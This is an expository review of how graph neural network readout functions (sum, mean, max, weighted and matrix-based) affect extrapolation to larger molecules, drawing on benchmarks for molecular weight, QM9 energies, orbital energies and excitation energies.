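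The vectors in the real network contain more than hydrogen counts, but the same argument applies to unbranched chains. After three rounds of message passing, only the four carbons nearest each end have vectors that differ from the rest, so in chains of nine or more carbons the mean of every coordinate has the form $a+b/n$. A trained network need not follow the tangent exactly, because the MLP could have another breakpoint between $1/30$ and $1/60$, but no training example indicates where it should be.

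Max pooling fails even within the training range because it loses the size of a long chain. An unbranched alkane with nine carbons contains every kind of atomic surroundings found in one with 60, so the largest value in each coordinate is the same for both. The network must therefore predict the same weight for both, however long it trains, although one weighs 128 g/mol and the other 844. Larger alkanes are more likely to contain an unusual arrangement of branches, which can give the network some information about size and may be why the error was not even higher.

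The sum network should in principle have been exact, because the hydrogen counts add up to $2n+2$ and the weight is a linear function of that total, $7.0135\,(2n+2)-12.011$. But the MLP after the readout has several non-linear layers, and a very good fit up to 30 carbons does not guarantee that its slope is exactly right beyond that. A slope that is 3% too low underestimates the weight by a further 0.42 g/mol for each carbon beyond 30, or 6.3 g/mol at 45 carbons, which is close to the measured error. Replacing the MLP with a single linear layer would probably remove most of the error, but the model could then represent only additive properties.

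Relative to its accuracy within the training range, the sum network did not extrapolate better than the mean network, since its error grew about 110-fold and the mean network's grew 90-fold. The sum network's error was roughly a tenth of the mean network's on both test sets. Schweidtmann and colleagues warn that choosing a readout by its performance on a standard test set could go wrong, because an error of 0.7 g/mol looks like a good result. But anyone who compared the three readouts on that test set would still have picked the sum.

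### Molecular weight in Chemprop

In the blog post *Why Don't Machine Learning Models Extrapolate?*, the cheminformatics specialist Pat Walters brought the same problem to the attention of people who use these models in drug discovery. Walters trained three models to predict molecular weight, using 750 random molecules lighter than 400 g/mol from ChEMBL, a database of bioactive compounds. The first was Chemprop, which uses a graph network. The second was LightGBM, which combines many decision trees and took as input a list of how often each small substructure occurs in the molecule. The third was a linear regression on the same list.

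On 250 other molecules below 400 g/mol, all three models' predictions had a correlation above 0.70 with the true weights. On 250 molecules between 500 and 800 g/mol, Chemprop and LightGBM predicted almost no weights above 400 g/mol, and their predictions did not correlate with the true weights. Linear regression extrapolated well. Walters concluded that a model can only predict values within the range of its training set. The April version of the post stated this in its title, Practical Cheminformatics' *Machine Learning Models Don’t Extrapolate* (2025).

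For decision trees, the conclusion is largely correct. A tree compares each input with thresholds and returns a constant fitted to a group of training molecules, so its output stops changing once an input has passed the last threshold. Chemprop's failure came from its aggregation setting. Zhou and Cheng, in *GNN’s can extrapolate for some properties, but there’s a trick*, reproduced the result and noticed that Walters had used mean aggregation. When they switched to norm aggregation, which divides the sum by a constant, Chemprop predicted the heavier molecules well. Mean aggregation was the package's default, according to Heid, Greenman and colleagues in *Chemprop*.

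Chemprop's input features make molecular weight especially easy to compute with a sum. Heid and colleagues describe each atom's features as including its atomic mass divided by 100 and its number of hydrogens. For ethanol, the mass features are 0.120, 0.120 and 0.160, which add up to 0.400. Multiplying by 100 and adding six hydrogens at 1.008 each gives the molecular weight, about 46.07 g/mol. The network therefore only has to learn a linear function of sums, and dividing those sums by a constant changes only their scale.

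The linear regression succeeded for a related reason. It multiplies the count of each substructure by a coefficient and adds the results, so every atom contributes according to its surroundings, as in a sum readout followed only by a linear layer. LightGBM received the same counts but did not compute a weighted sum of them.

The correction does not fix every use Walters had in mind. The post begins with chemists who train a model on weakly potent compounds and wonder why it never predicts a highly potent one. Potency depends on how a molecule fits a protein and is not a sum over its atoms, so there is no reason to expect norm aggregation to solve that problem.

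In *Chemprop: Aggregation and Extrapolation*, Huynh repeated the experiment with four aggregations and seven targets, using Chemprop's default settings. Five of the targets depend on molecular size when calculated with the software RDKit. They include molecular weight, polar surface area and logP, which describes how much a substance prefers oil to water. Sum and norm aggregation extrapolated well on these five, while mean and attentive aggregation did not. Mean and attentive aggregation did better on the two size-independent targets, which were weight per atom and the Balaban J index, a measure of the molecular graph's shape. Even they had difficulty with weight per atom.

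This agrees with the rule of matching the aggregation to the target, but it is weak evidence. Huynh shows scatter plots without error figures and says that firm conclusions would need better statistics. All the targets are calculated from formulas, so a sum of atomic contributions can be close to the exact answer, which is rarely true of a measured property. Huynh also defines extrapolation by the value of the target, so the test molecules for a size-independent target need not be larger than the training molecules. For example, test molecules with a high weight per atom may contain more chlorine or bromine.

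Zhou and Cheng report that graph networks such as Chemprop also did better than decision-tree models on molecules that were heavier, more polar and more fat-soluble than those in the training data. The models predicted ADMET properties, which describe how the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down and excretes a drug, and whether the drug is toxic. Their post refers to a preprint, probably *Data Scaling and Generalization Insights for Medicinal Chemistry Deep Learning Models* (2025), whose abstract reports tests of extrapolation to different property spaces. Graph networks and trees differ in many ways besides aggregation, so comparing them cannot isolate its effect.

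### From eight heavy atoms to nine

For their main test, Schweidtmann and colleagues used the QM9 dataset, whose molecules have up to nine heavy (non-hydrogen) atoms. They trained on 80% of the roughly 22,000 molecules with up to eight heavy atoms and kept the rest for validation and testing. They then tested on larger molecules, using the roughly 108,000 with exactly nine heavy atoms.

Schweidtmann and colleagues used two architectures. The simpler one, 1-GNN, is the network from the alkane test with more atom features and added bond features. Its input includes which atoms are bonded but not their positions in space. MXMNet also uses the distances and angles between atoms, and it passes messages along bonds and between all atoms within 5 Å of each other. The original MXMNet has a sum readout, which they replaced with a mean in one version and a maximum in another. They tried set2set, the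 learned readout described earlier, only on 1-GNN.

The table gives the mean absolute errors on molecules with nine heavy atoms, averaged over three training runs. The first eight targets are size-dependent and the last four are size-independent. The four atomisation energies are the internal energy at absolute zero ($U_0$) and at room temperature ($U$), the enthalpy ($H$) and the free energy ($G$). The LUMO is the lowest unoccupied orbital, and the gap is the energy difference between it and the HOMO.

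| Target | 1-GNN: sum | mean | max | set2set | MXMNet: sum | mean | max |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Polarisability ($a_0^3$) | 1.39 | 8.45 | 8.65 | 7.84 | 0.189 | 1.285 | 0.457 |
| Electronic spatial extent ($a_0^2$) | 83.6 | 236.0 | 229.5 | 227.0 | 104.8 | 199.3 | 182.3 |
| Zero-point energy (eV) | 0.029 | 0.366 | 0.313 | 0.451 | 0.002 | 0.045 | 0.008 |
| Heat capacity (cal/mol K) | 0.65 | 3.51 | 3.36 | 3.13 | 0.089 | 2.248 | 0.609 |
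| Atomisation, $U_0$ (eV) | 1.37 | 8.08 | 8.10 | 9.61 | 0.027 | 1.410 | 0.505 |
| Atomisation, $U$ (eV) | 1.24 | 8.37 | 8.12 | 8.22 | 0.027 | 1.207 | 0.503 |
| Atomisation, $H$ (eV) | 1.20 | 8.28 | 8.13 | 10.42 | 0.027 | 1.586 | 0.504 |
| Atomisation, $G$ (eV) | 1.14 | 7.67 | 7.36 | 8.75 | 0.027 | 2.122 | 0.501 |
| Dipole moment (debye) | 0.588 | 0.572 | 0.569 | 0.611 | 0.155 | 0.171 | 0.200 |
| HOMO energy (eV) | 0.142 | 0.140 | 0.142 | 0.158 | 0.227 | 0.069 | 0.074 |
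| LUMO energy (eV) | 0.179 | 0.171 | 0.167 | 0.173 | 0.070 | 0.071 | 0.082 |
| Gap (eV) | 0.226 | 0.219 | 0.208 | 0.219 | 0.390 | 0.119 | 0.126 |

The sum was the best readout for every size-dependent target in both architectures. For the atomisation energies, it reduced the error of 1-GNN by a factor of about 6 to 9. It reduced the error of MXMNet by a factor of about 19 compared with the maximum and 46 to 78 compared with the mean.

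The 1-GNN errors of 7 to 10 eV with a mean, maximum or set2set readout are about what one would expect from a network that treats molecules with nine heavy atoms as if they had eight. Adding a CH₂ group to a molecule adds two C–H bonds of about 4.3 eV each and one C–C bond of about 3.6 eV, roughly 12 eV in total. A heavy atom that brings fewer hydrogens usually adds less.

A sum also helped with these targets when the test molecules were no larger than the training molecules. On random splits of all of QM9, the error of 1-GNN on $U_0$ was 0.117 eV with a sum, 0.345 eV with a mean, 0.357 eV with a maximum and 0.437 eV with set2set. The sum was again best for all eight size-dependent targets, so, as with the alkanes, an ordinary test set would have been enough to choose the right readout.

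Set2set was not the best readout for any target on the larger molecules. It was slightly better than the mean and the maximum on polarisability and heat capacity, but the worst on $U_0$ and the enthalpy. Like the mean, it does not pass on the number of atoms. Gilmer and colleagues' record results with set2set were for test molecules of the same sizes as the training molecules, and Schweidtmann and colleagues found no advantage even when the sizes matched. On HOMO energies within QM9, set2set had an error of 134 meV, against 93 meV for each of the simple readouts.

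### Does the readout matter more in a complex network?

Schweidtmann and colleagues say that MXMNet has a much larger extrapolation error than 1-GNN when both use the same unphysical pooling. They suggest that the choice of readout could therefore be more important in more complex models. Their comparison holds for sum pooling on two size-independent targets, where MXMNet's error is about 1.6 times 1-GNN's for the HOMO and 1.7 times for the gap.

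On all eight size-dependent targets, MXMNet with a mean or maximum readout had a lower absolute error than 1-GNN with the same readout. With a mean, for example, its error on $U_0$ was 1.41 eV, compared with 8.08 eV for 1-GNN. But this error was 53 times that of a sum in MXMNet and only 6 times in 1-GNN, because MXMNet with a sum is so accurate. The relative increase was not always larger in MXMNet. For polarisability, replacing the sum with a maximum raised the error 6-fold in 1-GNN and only 2.4-fold in MXMNet.

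MXMNet's smaller absolute errors may come from its long-range messages. Many QM9 molecules are so small that an atom has most of the others within 5 Å. That atom's vector can then reflect the size of the whole molecule before the readout, and even mean pooling would preserve some of that information. In a molecule several times larger, 5 Å would no longer cover most of the other atoms, so this advantage would probably disappear.

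### Size and chemistry change together

The step from eight heavy atoms to nine is small, but nine atoms allow ring systems and combinations of functional groups that do not fit into eight, so part of the increase in error comes from unfamiliar chemistry. The four size-independent targets give a rough estimate of this part. In MXMNet with a mean readout, the errors on these targets were 1.5 to 1.8 times higher for molecules with nine heavy atoms than for unseen molecules with up to eight. The errors on the atomisation energies grew by a factor of 2.2 to 2.4 with a sum readout and 17 to 32 with a mean readout. Unfamiliar chemistry can therefore explain most of the sum network's loss of accuracy but only a small part of the mean network's.

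The results come from only three training runs, with no reported spread between them, so small differences mean little. The sum, mean and max versions of 1-GNN are within 9% of one another on every size-independent target, which is too close to rank them. The sixfold and fiftyfold differences on atomisation energy are large enough to be meaningful, particularly as the same pattern appears for all four energies.

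The electronic spatial extent, which measures how far the electrons spread out from the centre, is the exception among the size-dependent targets. MXMNet with a sum had an error of 1.8 $a_0^2$ within the training range and 104.8 $a_0^2$ on larger molecules, where it did worse than 1-GNN. The quantity grows with size but is not additive. An atom added at the end of a chain contributes more than one added near the middle, and stretching a molecule raises the value without adding atoms. The sum still did better than the other readouts tested.

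The classification itself can be debatable, as it is for the dipole moment. SchNet's developers, who built an earlier network for molecules, classified it as extensive. Schweidtmann and colleagues classify it as size-independent because one or a few polar groups dominate it in most molecules, and these groups can cancel each other depending on their orientation. In the experiment, sum pooling did slightly worse than mean pooling in 1-GNN and slightly better in MXMNet.

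### A sum readout for orbital energies

A sum readout most clearly hurt predictions of the HOMO energy and the gap. In MXMNet, its errors on larger molecules were 3.3 times those of a mean readout for both targets. The readouts differed little within the training range of up to eight heavy atoms, where the HOMO errors were 0.052 eV with a sum, 0.046 eV with a mean and 0.055 eV with a maximum, and the gap errors were all between 0.073 and 0.078 eV.

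Schweidtmann and colleagues describe this as overfitting, although the sum network did well on unseen molecules of familiar sizes.

Zhang, Charoenphakdee and Takamoto (2022) independently found the same problem in a more extreme form with larger molecules. In *Do Better QM9 Models Extrapolate as Better Quantum Chemical Property Predictors?*, they trained five networks on QM9 and tested them on molecules with 10, 11 and 12 heavy atoms from another database, Alchemy. They left out charged molecules and those with sulfur or chlorine, which do not occur in QM9. They also recalculated the properties with the program used for QM9 and corrected the remaining systematic differences with a linear fit.

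For the HOMO energy, they retrained three of the networks with sum, mean and max readouts. The results on molecules with 12 heavy atoms differed greatly between architectures:

- DimeNet++ had an error of 2,070 meV with a sum and between 77 and 81 meV with a mean or a maximum.
- EGNN had an error between 100 and 115 meV with every readout, and the sum was the best.
- ET, a transformer, had an error above 1,000 meV with every readout.

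On ordinary QM9 test molecules, DimeNet++ had an average error over five runs of 25.0 meV with sum pooling, 25.5 with mean pooling and 28.1 with max pooling. The gap between sum and mean is about the size of the variation between runs. A developer relying on this test would have chosen sum pooling, as the published DimeNet++ does for all twelve properties. But with sum pooling, the error was about 26 times higher on molecules with three more heavy atoms.

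Zhang and colleagues conclude that the best readout depends on the architecture as well as the property, and that this challenges the rule of averaging for intensive properties. EGNN did slightly better with the sum, but this is weak evidence for abandoning the rule. In DimeNet++, averaging reduced the error from 2,070 meV, which is too large to be useful, to the lowest of any network in the comparison.

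### What follows the readout

The way these networks turn atoms into a prediction probably explains much of the difference. DimeNet++ and MXMNet compute one number for each atom and, in their original versions, add these numbers. 1-GNN and EGNN add vectors and pass the total through an MLP, which can contain a constant that does not depend on the molecule's size.

HOMO energies in QM9 average about −6.5 eV, and more than four fifths of the molecules have exactly nine heavy atoms. A network that adds up one number per atom can fit these energies by assigning about a ninth of the total, −0.72 eV, to each heavy atom and its hydrogens. It would then predict a HOMO energy 0.72 eV too low for a molecule with ten heavy atoms and 2.2 eV too low for one with twelve. The measured errors of DimeNet++ were 0.68 eV at ten heavy atoms, 1.37 eV at eleven and 2.07 eV at twelve. Its errors on the HOMO–LUMO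 gap, which averages almost 7 eV, followed the same pattern. LUMO energies average close to zero, so each extra atom adds close to zero to the prediction, and DimeNet++ had an error of 0.11 eV at twelve heavy atoms despite its sum readout.

Zhang and colleagues observed that adding a different constant to the predictions for each molecule size would remove most of the error, as this explanation implies. MXMNet's error of 0.23 eV is smaller than the explanation predicts for one additional atom, so it must have learned some of the correction from the smaller molecules in its training set. ET does not fit the explanation, since switching it to mean pooling did not help, so something else in that network must also have failed.

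An MLP after the readout has the opposite weakness, because its output need not keep growing in proportion to the total. Its predictions of an orbital energy can stay steady as molecules get larger, but its predictions of an atomisation energy can become inaccurate. The table gives errors in eV for the four networks with sum readouts, on test molecules of the same sizes as the training molecules and on the largest test molecules.

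| Network | After the sum | Heavy atoms in training → test | HOMO error | $U_0$ error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1-GNN | MLP | up to 8 → 9 | 0.110 → 0.142 | 0.180 → 1.365 |
| MXMNet | Nothing | up to 8 → 9 | 0.052 → 0.227 | 0.011 → 0.027 |
| EGNN | MLP | up to 9 → 12 | 0.029 → 0.100 | 0.013 → 20.7 |
| DimeNet++ | Nothing | up to 9 → 12 | 0.025 → 2.070 | 0.006 → 0.230 |

EGNN failed on energies even though it has the readout recommended for them. Its error on $U_0$ was 6.1 eV at ten heavy atoms, 13.1 eV at eleven and 20.7 eV at twelve. The error grew by 6 to 8 eV with each added atom, which is a large part of what an atom contributes. Its errors on polarisability followed a similar pattern, and changing the readout did not remove them. To extrapolate to larger molecules, a model that uses a sum therefore also needs a suitable final step after it. If the target is a total, that means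 a linear step or none.

The four networks differ in many ways besides the layers after the readout, so the comparison is not a controlled experiment. A cleaner test would vary only those layers within one architecture. But the pattern fits the alkane test, where the MLP after the sum probably caused the remaining error of 6.5 g/mol.

If a network adds or averages one number per atom, every prediction must be either strictly proportional to the molecule's size or strictly independent of it. *Coupled-cluster molecular properties across the main group that extrapolate beyond training size* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that this limit applies to sum and mean pooling in general. However, an MLP after the readout can represent other relationships, though not reliably beyond its training data.

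### Errors that come from the data

Much of the error on $U_0$ in Alchemy seems to come from a mismatch between the databases rather than from the size of the molecules. Apart from EGNN, the networks had very different accuracies on some properties, but their errors on $U_0$ all rose from between 6 and 14 meV on QM9 to between 203 and 230 meV on Alchemy molecules with ten heavy atoms. This jump came with the change of database, and the errors then grew slowly with each further atom, reaching between 230 and 292 meV at twelve.

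Zhang and colleagues checked one such mismatch. They found 1,706 molecules that occur in both the QM9 test set and Alchemy, with atomic positions computed separately for each database. For these molecules, ET's error on $U_0$ was 9.8 meV with the QM9 positions and 28.1 meV with the Alchemy positions, although the number of atoms was the same. The difference of 18 meV is far too small to explain EGNN's error of 20.7 eV or DimeNet++'s 2 eV on the HOMO, but it matters for networks that extrapolate well.

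The benchmark also shows that accuracy on molecules of familiar sizes is a poor predictor of accuracy on larger ones. SchNet's error on HOMO energies was 41 meV in QM9 and 124 meV for molecules with twelve heavy atoms. The newer ET had a lower error in QM9, at 23 meV, but its error at twelve heavy atoms was 1,023 meV. Holding out the largest training molecules for validation would probably expose such failures in many cases, since the errors of DimeNet++ and ET were already large one atom beyond the training range.

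Current practice is largely to choose the readout by property. *Multi-Task Fine-Tuning Enables Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Atomistic Models* (2026) computes one number per atom, then sums these numbers for polarisability, zero-point energy and heat capacity, and averages them for the HOMO, the LUMO and the gap. It also gives each chemical element a fixed contribution, fitted to the training data by least squares. For the summed properties, this fit is a small linear regression on the molecule's composition, much like the one Walters used to extrapolate molecular weight, and the network only has to learn the remainder. The method omits these contributions for dielectric constants because the test materials include elements absent from the training data.

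## Experiments on properties that neither a sum nor a mean describes

Averaging keeps a predicted orbital energy from growing with the size of the molecule, but the average can still be wrong. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with the ionisation energy, the energy needed to remove an electron, which is 12.6 eV for water and 13.8 eV for carbon dioxide. A system containing one molecule of each, far apart, has an ionisation energy of 12.6 eV, because the most easily removed electron belongs to the water. A sum gives 26.4 eV, and a mean over the atoms gives 13.2 eV because both molecules have three atoms. The mean is correct only if both molecules have the same ionisation energy.

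### Orbital energies, excitation energies and polarisability

The HOMO energy is roughly the negative of the ionisation energy, so it behaves the same way. If a system has separate parts, its HOMO is the highest of the parts' HOMOs, and its LUMO is the lowest of the parts' LUMOs.

An excitation energy is the energy needed to lift a molecule from its ground state to a higher electronic state, for example by absorbing light. Chemists number the excited states S₁, S₂, S₃ and so on, from the lowest up. Light can excite either of two separate molecules, so a pair has all the excitation energies of both. Suppose that molecule A has excitation energies of 4.0 and 6.0 eV, and that molecule B, with the same number of atoms, has 4.6 and 5.4 eV. The pair then has 4.0, 4.6, 5.4 and 6.0 eV. A readout that treats each state separately combines A's S₁ with B's S₁, and A's S₂ with B's S₂:

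| State | A | B | Pair, correct | Sum | Mean | Minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S₁ | 4.0 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 8.6 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| S₂ | 6.0 | 5.4 | 4.6 | 11.4 | 5.7 | 5.4 |

The minimum gives the correct S₁ but an S₂ that is 0.8 eV too high, because the pair's second excitation is B's first excitation and the readout compares only S₂ values.

Polarisability measures how strongly an electric field shifts a molecule's electrons. The polarisabilities of separate molecules add up, and a sum readout worked best for this property in QM9. But in a chain of alternating single and double bonds, electrons can move along much of the chain, and polarisability can grow faster than the chain's length. Once the atomic contributions stop changing with chain length, their sum can grow only in proportion to that length.

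A model is size-consistent if its prediction for two non-interacting systems together follows correctly from its predictions for each alone. A sum is size-consistent for polarisability but not for excitation energies. It also has a separate problem with long chains.

### The orbital-weighted average

For orbital energies, Chen and colleagues propose an orbital-weighted average. One network computes an energy $\varepsilon_i$ for each atom, and another computes a score $s_i$ that determines the atom's weight:

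$$E_{\text{HOMO}}=\sum_i w_i\,\varepsilon_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

This is a weighted average, like attentive aggregation, so duplicating a molecule leaves the prediction unchanged. Training penalises errors in both the energy and the weights, and each weight should match the fraction of the HOMO on its atom. These fractions come from the quantum-chemical calculations that produced the training data, and the trained model does not need them for new molecules.

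This readout gives the right answer for water and carbon dioxide together when nearly all the weight is on the water. Training on the two molecules separately would not be enough to find such weights. Adding a constant to every score in a molecule does not change its weights, so nothing would determine whether water or carbon dioxide gets the higher scores. Molecules in which several groups compete for the HOMO do provide comparisons between groups.

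Chen and colleagues built a dataset of such molecules, LocalOrb, by attaching 41 functional groups to carbon chains with and without alternating double bonds. They trained on 4,000 molecules, most in several three-dimensional shapes, and tested on 15,462 others. The results depended on how widely the HOMO spreads over the molecule:

- Sum pooling had very large errors for both localised and delocalised orbitals.
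- Mean pooling did better than max pooling when the HOMO was spread out and worse when it was concentrated on a few atoms.
- The orbital-weighted average was among the best for both kinds, and at least as accurate as a benchmark that used the true fractions as weights.
- A weighted average without training on the fractions did somewhat worse.

The last comparison isolates the value of the physical information, since both networks have the same architecture. Chen and colleagues also enlarged a network that uses mean pooling, and it did not get better, so the extra parameters do not explain the improvement.

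They then used OE62, a set of about 62,000 organic molecules from crystal structures. The root mean squared error for the HOMO energy was 0.18 eV with mean pooling and 0.15 eV with the orbital-weighted average, and the improvement was greatest for the largest molecules. This result is encouraging for extrapolation but does not test it, because the researchers drew the training molecules at random from the same set.

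The choice of readout mattered less in SchNet, which uses message passing, than in a network with a fixed description of each atom's surroundings. Chen and colleagues suggest that message passing combines information from neighbouring atoms and so makes up for some of the readout's faults. *Analyzing Atomic Interactions in Molecules as Learned by Neural Networks* supports this explanation. It found that networks trained on HOMO or LUMO energies learn to use information from farther away than networks trained on atomisation energies.

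This may be why a sum does not always fail visibly at familiar sizes. In *Machine learning frontier orbital energies of nanodiamonds* (2022), a message-passing network with mean pooling had the lowest errors in predicting the orbital energies of tiny diamond particles, 0.16 eV for the HOMO and 0.19 eV for the LUMO. The same network with sum pooling was among the next best. Many models now use learned weighting. For example, *Informing Geometric Deep Learning with Electronic Interactions to Accelerate Quantum Chemistry* (2021) uses an attention-weighted average for orbital energies and a sum for polarisability.

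### Soft maximum and soft minimum

A simpler method derives the weights from the atomic energies themselves. Malosso, How and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable machine learning of excited-state dynamics with extremal pooling*, compute two numbers for each atom, one for the HOMO and one for the LUMO. A soft maximum combines the HOMO values, a soft minimum combines the LUMO values, and the difference between the results is the excitation energy. Both use the formula

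$$\frac{\sum_i h_i\,e^{\alpha h_i}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha h_j}},$$

with $\alpha=10$ per eV for the maximum and $-10$ per eV for the minimum.

They apply this to liquid water after it has absorbed ultraviolet light. An earlier model of theirs, which summed atomic contributions and was trained only on boxes of 64 water molecules, reproduced the known reactions at that size. But in a box of 512 molecules, a sum would treat the system as eight copies of the small box and so include eight excitations instead of one. The researchers trained the new model on boxes of 32, 64 and 128 molecules and used it to simulate 512. Quantum-chemical simulations of the process had been limited to 64 molecules and less than a picosecond, so there is no direct reference for the 512-molecule simulations.

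Malosso and colleagues say that enlarging the system leaves the excitation energy unchanged. This is exactly true when the system is duplicated, but only approximately true when the added atoms differ from those that hold the excitation. Suppose one atom has the lowest value, 0 eV, and 100 others have 0.5 eV. Each of the others has a relative weight of $e^{-5}\approx0.007$, and together they raise the soft minimum from 0 to 0.20 eV. If the others are at 1 eV, the shift is below 0.005 eV. The method therefore suits excitations whose atoms have values well below those of the surrounding atoms.

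### A matrix that grows with the molecule

A weighted average is not enough for the states above S₁, so *Toward universal excited-state machine-learned potentials* (Friederich, 2026) uses a matrix $H$ with one row and one column per atom. In its model, LEH-MACE (LEH stands for local excitation Hamiltonian), the message-passing network MACE computes a vector for each atom. One MLP turns each atom's vector into a diagonal entry $H_{ii}$. Another computes an entry $H_{ij}$ for each pair of atoms less than 5 Å apart, and all other entries are zero. The excitation energies are the eigenvalues of $H$, the numbers $\lambda$ for which $Hv=\lambda v$ has a non-zero solution $v$.

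The pair from the table above shows how this works. If molecule A has two atoms with diagonal entries of 5 and a coupling of 1 between them, its eigenvalues are $5-1=4$ and $5+1=6$. With a coupling of 0.4, molecule B has 4.6 and 5.4. The matrix for the pair is

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}5&1&0&0\\1&5&0&0\\0&0&5&0.4\\0&0&0.4&5\end{pmatrix},$$

and its eigenvalues are 4.0, 4.6, 5.4 and 6.0, as required.

When two molecules are far enough apart, no messages pass between them and every matrix entry that links them is zero. Adding zeros for the atoms of molecule B to an eigenvector of molecule A's matrix then gives an eigenvector of the whole matrix with the same eigenvalue. The same is true for B, and together these are all the eigenvalues of the whole matrix. Size consistency is therefore exact for any weights, even before training. In Friederich's test with molecules 10 Å apart, the predictions for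 the pair and for the separate molecules agreed to within $10^{-14}$ eV.

The couplings also let a local rule produce an effect that spans the molecule. For a chain of $n$ atoms with diagonal entries of 5 and couplings of 1 between neighbours, the lowest eigenvalue is $5-2\cos\frac{\pi}{n+1}$. This is 4.0 for two atoms, 3.08 for ten and 3.02 for twenty, and it levels off towards 3 as the chain grows. Schweidtmann and colleagues point to the same levelling off in the Hückel model, a simple theory of alternating double bonds. A network that learned the entries 5 and 1 from short chains would also give the right eigenvalue for long ones.

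Friederich trained on about 169,000 geometries of 76,621 molecules with up to ten heavy atoms. The reference energies are from time-dependent density functional theory (TD-DFT), a standard approximate method for excited states. One comparison model uses the same MACE network but a soft-minimum readout for each state, so comparing with it isolates the effect of the readout. Another, X-MACE, is a separate model. The table shows mean absolute errors in eV for S₁ to S₃.

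| Test molecules | LEH-MACE | Soft minimum | X-MACE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random, up to 10 heavy atoms | 0.177 | 0.167 | 0.168 |
| Larger, 11 to 20 heavy atoms | 0.168 | 0.187 | 0.208 |
| Dyes | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.96 |
| Ladder molecules, up to 30 heavy atoms | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Pairs of separate molecules | 0.15 to 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The ladder molecules are series of increasingly long conjugated molecules, such as chains of linked rings.

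The pairs show the effect of the readout most clearly. When given the same molecules one at a time, the soft-minimum network had an error of 0.19 eV. On the pairs, its error was 0.20 eV for S₁ but 0.73 eV for S₂ and S₃, as the worked example would suggest. Friederich then ran this network on each molecule separately and merged the two lists of energies, which reduced the error to 0.15 eV. A user could do the same for molecules that are clearly separate and would not need the matrix, which is more useful when there is no obvious way to divide the system.

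On the ladder molecules, too, LEH-MACE's advantage was mainly in the states above S₁. Its error for S₂ and S₃ was 0.24 eV, against 0.58 eV for the soft minimum, but for S₁ it was 0.60 eV against 0.66 eV. After further training on geometries from simulated excited-state motion, the soft minimum had the lower S₁ error on these molecules, 0.32 eV against 0.43 eV, with each model averaged over four training runs. It was also better along simulated trajectories of five test molecules, with an average S₁ error of 0.15 eV against 0.29 eV. LEH-MACE overestimated S₁ where long conjugation or twisting lowers it, and Friederich does not yet know why. The toy chain shows that such a matrix can represent the lowering, so the problem is probably in what the network learned.

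Suitable training data can also replace some of the built-in structure. When Friederich added dyes to the training set, both readouts had an error of 0.17 eV on dyes with unfamiliar molecular frameworks, down from 0.29 eV for LEH-MACE and 0.37 eV for the soft minimum. On the ladder molecules, which were still not in the training set, LEH-MACE continued to have the lower error, at 0.32 eV against 0.49 eV for the soft minimum.

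The proof is exact only under the assumption that every excitation stays on one of the separate molecules. The matrix has no states in which an electron moves from one molecule to the other, and no long-range coupling between excitations. The assumption was harmless for the pairs in this test, because their true energies shifted by at most 10 meV at a distance of 5 Å. Friederich expects it to fail where one molecule readily donates electrons to the other.

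### Why X-MACE fails on larger molecules

X-MACE also obtains its energies as eigenvalues, but its matrix is always 4×4. The model sums a vector of 16 numbers over all atoms, and an MLP turns the total into the matrix entries. In a larger molecule, the total is outside the training range, so the MLP has to extrapolate. EGNN had the same weakness on atomisation energies.

The forces on the atoms support this diagnosis. A force is the slope of the energy with respect to an atom's position. If the energy is $D(s)$, where $s$ is the sum and $D$ the MLP, the force is

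$$F=-D'(s)\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial r}.$$

If $D$ becomes too flat beyond the training range, the forces shrink but keep their direction. The real model has 16 sums, but the argument is similar. Friederich found this pattern in the ground-state forces. On average, X-MACE predicted 97% of the correct force for molecules with 10 to 14 heavy atoms, 77% for 15 to 19 and 66% for 20. The correlation with the correct forces stayed at 0.95 or above. LEH-MACE, which adds up one ground-state energy per atom, predicted 99% of the correct force at every size.

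X-MACE used fewer of the training labels, which might have put it at a disadvantage. Friederich therefore trained LEH-MACE on the same labels, with 30,000 molecules, and its error on larger molecules was still lower than X-MACE's (0.182 eV against 0.246 eV). Summing per state, as the OMNI-P2x architecture does, failed as expected from the worked example. The predicted excitation energies for pairs of molecules were off by about 6 eV, roughly the excitation energy of one extra molecule.

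### Separating size from chemistry

Another of Friederich's experiments shows how easily a test on larger molecules can mislead. The models trained on molecules with up to eight heavy atoms from QCDGE, a public database of excitation energies, and the test molecules had nine or ten. The errors for S₁ to S₃, in eV, were:

| Readout or model | Up to 8 heavy atoms | 9 heavy atoms | 10 heavy atoms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
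| LEH-MACE | 0.090 | 0.115 | 0.256 |
| Soft minimum | 0.092 | 0.117 | 0.265 |
| Mean | 0.102 | 0.134 | 0.280 |
| Sum | 0.103 | 0.139 | 0.293 |
| X-MACE | 0.182 | 0.260 | 0.849 |

The error of LEH-MACE more than doubled from nine to ten heavy atoms, but this may reflect a change in the source of the molecules rather than a failure to extrapolate in size. The database takes its molecules with up to nine heavy atoms from QM9 and those with ten from another collection, GDB-11. As a control, Friederich trained LEH-MACE on a random sample of the same number of molecules, 83% of which had nine heavy atoms and none ten. Its error was 0.112 eV at nine heavy atoms and 0.233 eV at ten, so the jump remained almost as large.

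The control model still had to extrapolate by one atom, so it does not fully separate the effect of size from the effect of changing collections. However, leaving out all molecules with nine heavy atoms had raised the error on molecules of that size by only 0.003 eV. One more atom therefore adds very little error when the chemistry stays the same, and most of the jump in error must come from the change of collection. X-MACE is an exception, since its error rose far more than the other models' errors on the same molecules.

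Sum pooling did surprisingly well here, given how badly DimeNet++ with a sum predicted HOMO energies for molecules with just one additional atom. The atoms' vectors can probably reflect the size of such small molecules before the readout, as in MXMNet. The training set also contained molecules of several sizes, so the model could learn a correction from them. When trained on 10,000 molecules and tested on molecules with 11 to 20 heavy atoms, a sum readout had almost twice the error of LEH-MACE.

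### Polarisability of long chains

He and colleagues tested their model, HARP, on polarisability, which can grow faster than the number of atoms in a molecule. They trained HARP on molecules with at most 24 atoms and tested it on chains of one to eight thiophenes, which are sulfur-containing rings. The chains have 9 to 58 atoms. From one ring to eight, the number of atoms rises 6.4-fold and the polarisability about 12-fold.

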